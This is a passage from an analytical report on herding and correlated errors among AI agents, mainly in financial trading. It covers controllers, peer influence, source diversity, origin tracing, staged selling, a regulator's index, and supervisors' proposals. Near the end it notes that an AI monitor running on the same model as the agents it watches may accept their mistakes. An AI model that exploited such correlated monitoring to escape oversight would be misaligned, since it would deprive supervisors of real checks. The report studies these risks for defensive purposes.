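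Adit Jain and Vikram Krishnamurthy developed a control method of this kind for language models that judge a question in turn. In one version, a central controller decides whether the next agent should reveal its own reading of the evidence or may follow the group. In another, the controller offers autonomous agents incentives to reveal what they know. Because independent readings take resources, the controller asks for them while the group is still uncertain and allows herding once the group's belief is strong enough. Jain and Krishnamurthy tested the method on hate-speech classification and product reviews, and found that it delayed herding and made the group's estimates more accurate.

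Any such stopping rule depends on the agents' errors being independent. If four agents were copies of one model and always agreed, they would produce a lead of four immediately, but the verdict would be right 70% of the time, not 96.7%. A controller that does not track which agents share a model will stop too early and assign too much confidence to the result.

### Changing what agents see

Cho and colleagues found that prompt-based controls had minimal effect on herding, so telling agents to think for themselves may not be enough if they can see everything, though it would be easier than limiting what they see. The order of the peers' answers did have a large effect. When the peers who agreed with the agent came first, the agent switched its answer often only if there were no more than two of them.

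Removing the peers' credentials would achieve less. Agents switched 55% of the time when the disagreeing peer was an expert in the subject and 48% when the peer was an expert in another subject. They switched 54% of the time when the peer was an employer and 52% when the peer was an employee.

Instructions had much larger effects in the market experiments. A sentence about when herding is profitable made models herd, and advice against chasing momentum made bubbles smaller. Those instructions described a particular trading strategy, which may be easier for a model to apply than a general request to resist influence. A developer who relies on a prompt should therefore measure how often the agents switch, both with and without the prompt.

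A safeguard that makes agents harder to influence also makes them harder to correct. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a peer, whose errors are independent, is right 80% of the time. The agent's accuracy rises to 80% if it always adopts the peer's answer, but only to 70% if a safeguard makes it keep its own answer in half of their disagreements. If the peer is compromised and always wrong, the same safeguard raises the agent's accuracy from zero to 30%. Since the safeguard lowers accuracy by 10 points with a good peer and raises it by 30 with a compromised one, it improves average accuracy only if more than a quarter of the peers are compromised.

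A selective safeguard would avoid much of this loss by having the agent check a peer's evidence before switching. In the live trading experiment, one agent checked and corrected a colleague's false news item, but the colleague kept the error in its notes. Tests of resistance to influence should therefore count both the good corrections and the bad answers that agents reject.

### Assigning different sources

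When the problem is a shared source, the obvious remedy is to give agents different sources. The closest test of this is Song's trading experiment, in which agents with separate documents acted almost independently. Agents that shared documents did not consistently earn more.

Variety does have a drawback if one source is better than the rest. Suppose one rating service is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table compares three ways of using them.

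| How the agents use the services | Average client gets a wrong answer | All clients get a wrong answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the best service | 10% | 10% |
| Each service advises a third of the agents | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Everyone follows the majority of the three | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Having every agent consult all three services is best for the average client. Dividing the agents among the services produces more wrong answers in total, but it is the better choice if the main worry is that all the agents will be wrong at once. The calculation assumes that the services do their own research. If all three republish one agency's report, neither arrangement offers any protection.

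### Counting each origin once

Tracing claims to their origins deals with that last problem. Each statement would carry a record of the document or test it came from, and an agent would count statements with the same origin as one piece of evidence.

Suppose a purchasing agent with no prior view of a supplier receives ten messages about it. Eight say the supplier is bad, all repeating the result of a single test, and two say it is good, each reporting a separate test. Every test is right 70% of the time. If the agent treats each message as a separate test, it will count six more tests against the supplier than for it and put the odds that the supplier is bad at (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. If it counts the repeated test only once, it will have two tests for the supplier and one against, which makes the odds 7 to 3 that the supplier is good.

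An origin record also makes corrections more effective. If a news item turns out to be false, the system can find every note that relies on it, including notes by agents that never saw the original item.

A link to a web page is not enough for this method, because two newspapers can publish the same reporter's work at separate links. The method also needs to distinguish agents that only repeat a claim from those that add evidence, for example by telephoning the supplier to confirm it. Companies may be unwilling to reveal which client documents their agents used, and an attacker could invent ten separate origins for one false claim. None of the experiments described so far tested whether language models properly discount repeated claims when given a record of where the claims came from, so the case for the method rests more on theory than on evidence.

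### Mixing models

A team of agents that runs on several companies' models has some protection against a fault in one of them. But Kohli's simulated market showed that mixing models offers little protection against false information that reaches all of them.

Mixing models does less to reduce ordinary errors, because models from different companies make many of the same ones. It can also lower a team's accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and a developer adds two that are each right 70% of the time. Even if all three make errors independently, their majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time. The two weaker models can outvote the better one even though their agreement is weaker evidence than its answer alone. Similarly, on the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models did about six percentage points worse than the best model.

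Weighting the votes by accuracy prevents this loss, but the weaker models then add little. Two independent 70% models that agree give odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of their answer, while the 90% model gives odds of 9 to 1 for its own, so the 90% model should always prevail. A third independent 70% model that agreed with the other two would raise their odds to 12.7 to 1, enough to overrule the 90% model. If the weaker models' errors are correlated, it takes even more of them to overrule it.

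A developer should therefore test the whole mixture of agents on its intended task, including how the agents respond to each other. In the pension-fund experiment, some advanced models began to follow price trends when they traded among models that did, so agents that are sensible on their own can still produce a bubble together.

### Spreading out the selling

Kohli's main proposals change when and how the agents sell, without changing their models. The first is to vary the automatic risk rules across clients, so that their agents have different volatility limits, estimate volatility over different periods and respond to different losses. The second is to spread large orders over several days. The third is a participation breaker, which limits the agents' combined trading to 10% of a normal day's volume once it has passed 20%.

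Kohli tested each change in pairs of five-year simulations that had the same share returns, clients and initial views, so the change was the main difference between them. Agents held 5% of the market. The table shows how each change affected the worst 1% of five-day losses that the agents caused, and how it affected client welfare. Welfare is measured as the steady annual return that clients would find as attractive as their actual, variable one.

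| Change | Effect on the agents' worst losses | Client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% | +3 |
| Advice that depends more on each client's circumstances | +6% | +41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −226 |
| Orders staged over five days | −24% | +40 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | −2 |
| Participation breaker | −35% | 0 |
| Last three together | −63% | +36 |

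Kohli found no evidence that provider diversity changes these losses in either direction, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The combination reduced them by 63%, with a margin of four points, and the reduction ranged from 59% to 70% across 14 changes to the model's assumptions. The gain in client welfare is much less certain. None of the welfare effects was distinguishable from zero in the runs with changed assumptions, and Kohli claims only that the combination does not measurably reduce welfare.

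The participation breaker probably adds little to the other two measures. If varied rules and staged orders worked independently, together they would cut the losses by 1 − 0.48 × 0.76, or about 64%, which is as much as all three achieved. The breaker limited trading on 14.6% of days when Kohli used it alone and on 0.7% of days when he combined it with the others. It may be most useful as a backstop for a shock that the other two measures do not contain.

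Random noise made outcomes worse because it gave agents reasons to trade that were unrelated to the market or their clients. At the strongest setting, the average portfolio turned over more than 11 times a year, about ten times the normal rate, and clients paid for the extra trades. Smaller amounts of noise had no clear effect on the losses but still reduced welfare. In the prediction market, more randomness also made copies of a model disagree more often without making them more accurate.

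### Matching the remedy to the selling rule

Staged execution and varied rules work against different triggers. Many agents in the model sell when volatility rises. Volatility estimates use squared price changes, so a 4% fall in one day adds 16 to the total, while four daily falls of 1% add only 4. Kohli therefore expected staged orders to prevent agents from reacting to volatility their own sales had caused. Other agents sell after their client has lost a certain amount. Four falls of 1% add up to much the same loss as one of 4%, so for these agents the simple theory predicted that varied thresholds would work better.

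The full simulation showed the opposite of this prediction. When every agent had a volatility limit, varied rules cut the worst losses by 65% and staged orders cut them by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, staged orders cut the worst losses by 34%, and the 8% reduction from varied rules was indistinguishable from zero.

Kohli's explanation is that volatility limits mostly respond to turbulence that the agents did not cause. Slower selling cannot remove that turbulence, but varied rules stop the agents from all responding to it at once. Loss limits produce large, sudden sales, which do less damage when buyers have several days to absorb them. Varying the thresholds helps less with loss limits because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach them at different times.

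In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, the combined safeguards reduced the extra fall caused by the agents from 858 to 252 basis points. The 252 figure has a margin of error of 263 basis points, so the safeguards may have removed nearly all of the extra fall or less than half of it. They reduced it from 253 to 67 basis points in the 1998 replay and from 178 to 31 in the 2011 replay, also with wide margins of error.

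These results may overstate the benefit of staged execution, because nobody in the model trades ahead of the agents. After the first day, a platform that sells over five days still has four days of orders to place, and other traders may guess this and sell first, as some did with the portfolio insurers in 1987. The platform could vary the schedule to make it harder to predict, but staged selling would still leave clients exposed for longer if a crash continued. An average over five years of simulated returns may not show how much that matters to a client who needs the money that week.

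### Why shared error and synchronized selling need different remedies

When agents share a mistaken belief, correcting it requires evidence or judgement that doesn't contain the same mistake, such as an independent source or a model that reads the report differently. But agents can also sell at the same time when all their beliefs are correct. If volatility really has doubled, agents with the same volatility limit will all sell, even if their models come from different companies and they consulted many sources. A safeguard against this has to change the size or timing of their orders.

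The distinction is unusually sharp in Kohli's model, where agents' views mostly move money between shares and fixed risk rules drive market-wide selling. Making advice more personal therefore reduced crowding in individual shares, by 15% among agents that acted strongly on their views, but did not reduce market-wide losses. Kohli also recommends provider diversity to reduce crowding, although the reduction was only 5% (±3 points) in the same group. Provider diversity might do more if language models, rather than fixed rules, decided when to sell.

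Slower and more varied selling limits the damage from a shared error. When Kohli gave every agent the same false information, combining the two reduced the market's fall from 122 to 64 basis points, although the agents were just as wrong. In the opening example, the thousand advisers would still believe that the manufacturer could not pay its debts, but the company would have more time to deny it before most of the shares were sold.

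### Measuring joint selling without client records

No single platform can see whether its agents are about to sell at the same time as everyone else's. Kohli proposes an index that a regulator could calculate from the agents' combined trades and public prices:

FI = 10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − κ).

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, s is the typical daily variation in the agents' net trading as a share of normal volume, Y is the strength of price impact and κ is the loop gain. If σ is 1.2%, s is 4%, Y is 1 and κ is close to zero, the index is 24.

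Kohli calculated the index from the first half of 240 simulated markets with varied settings and used it to forecast the agents' worst losses in the second half. In markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in losses (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for provider concentration. The forecasts were still off by an average of 39 basis points, when the typical loss was 87. All the markets also came from the same basic model, so testing whether the index works outside that model would require real trading data.

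Platforms could supply the necessary totals without revealing any client's trades. Each would scale its clients' trades to a typical size of 1 and contribute only their sum to an encrypted total. If S is the total for N clients, the average of S² is N + N(N − 1)ρ, so

N_eff = N² / (average of S²).

For 1,000 clients, S is typically about 32 in either direction if they are independent, and about 700 if their average correlation is 0.49. At that correlation, the effective number of independent opinions is 2.

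Adding random noise to the published total protects individual clients further. With ten million clients, a participation breaker that used the noisy total reduced losses by 41%, the same as one that used the true total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise often triggered the breaker on ordinary days, and it reduced losses by only 24%.

### What supervisors require and what they propose

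Some relevant rules are already in force, though regulators did not write them for AI agents that make similar decisions. US exchanges halt trading when the market falls 7% in a day. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, reports in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and other authorities have extended their operational-resilience frameworks to cover critical outside suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. These frameworks mainly guard against a supplier's failure, but a model that is always available could still give all its users the same bad advice.

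The Bank of England has not yet adopted a rule for agentic trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank's frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. Reuters called this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, 2026). Breeden listed several safeguards for the Bank to explore, including market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models and building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Breeden added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

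At the same conference, Adrian (2026) warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. An exchange can stop all trading in a share, but nobody can easily stop trades that dealers arrange with each other. Faster AI trading may spread to these markets, which also have fewer buyers to absorb a wave of sales.

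In July, Adrian recommended that authorities map which institutions depend on the same AI suppliers, monitor correlated strategies and run stress tests that include interactions between AI systems. These proposals address the whole market, which rules for individual firms cannot do. They would also produce some of the data needed for Kohli's index.

The Bank of England is already working on one such test with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* summary sheet (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The project's aims include comparing these agents with rule-based ones, finding out what makes their behaviour correlated and exploring interventions. The comparison would help to show how far Kohli's results, which come from rule-based agents, apply to language models.

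The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, drafted voluntary recommendations in June 2026. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure can lead to herding and worsen periods of market stress. But its 12 practices concern what each institution does by itself, such as testing and supervising its systems and managing its suppliers, so an institution could follow all of them and still sell at the same moment as its competitors. The final version, published on 15 October, is also voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports.

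In the draft, the FSB notes that people cannot monitor large numbers of agents in real time and that effective monitoring may require another AI agent. This could add to the correlation if the monitor runs on the same model as the agents it watches, because it may accept their mistakes.

### The objection to enforced diversity

None of these supervisors proposes a quota for AI models. Adrian recommends the milder step of not favouring a small set of approved providers, since this would increase common dependencies, but also acknowledges the benefits of known suppliers. Requiring diversity would sacrifice some of those benefits and might keep worse models in use.

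Suppose the best model gives wrong advice on 5% of days and the next best on 10%. A rule that moved half the clients from the best model to the next best would raise the average client's error rate from 5% to 7.5%. If the two models' errors were independent, all the clients would receive wrong advice together on only 0.5% of days. With a correlation of 0.4, about the average that Begin and colleagues measured between different models, this would happen on 3.1% of days. At that correlation, the rule would increase wrong advice by half while reducing the days when all clients receive it by about two fifths.

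That trade-off could be a good one if a simultaneous failure would cause a bank run or a market crash, and a bad one if the agents were recommending restaurants. It may also get worse over time. If more capable models make more similar errors, as several of the comparisons suggest, a regulator who wanted real variety would increasingly have to rely on weaker models.

The objection is weaker where several models are about equally good, or where a second model serves only as a check or as a replacement during an outage. It hardly applies to varying risk rules and staging orders, because these safeguards let every client keep using the best available model.
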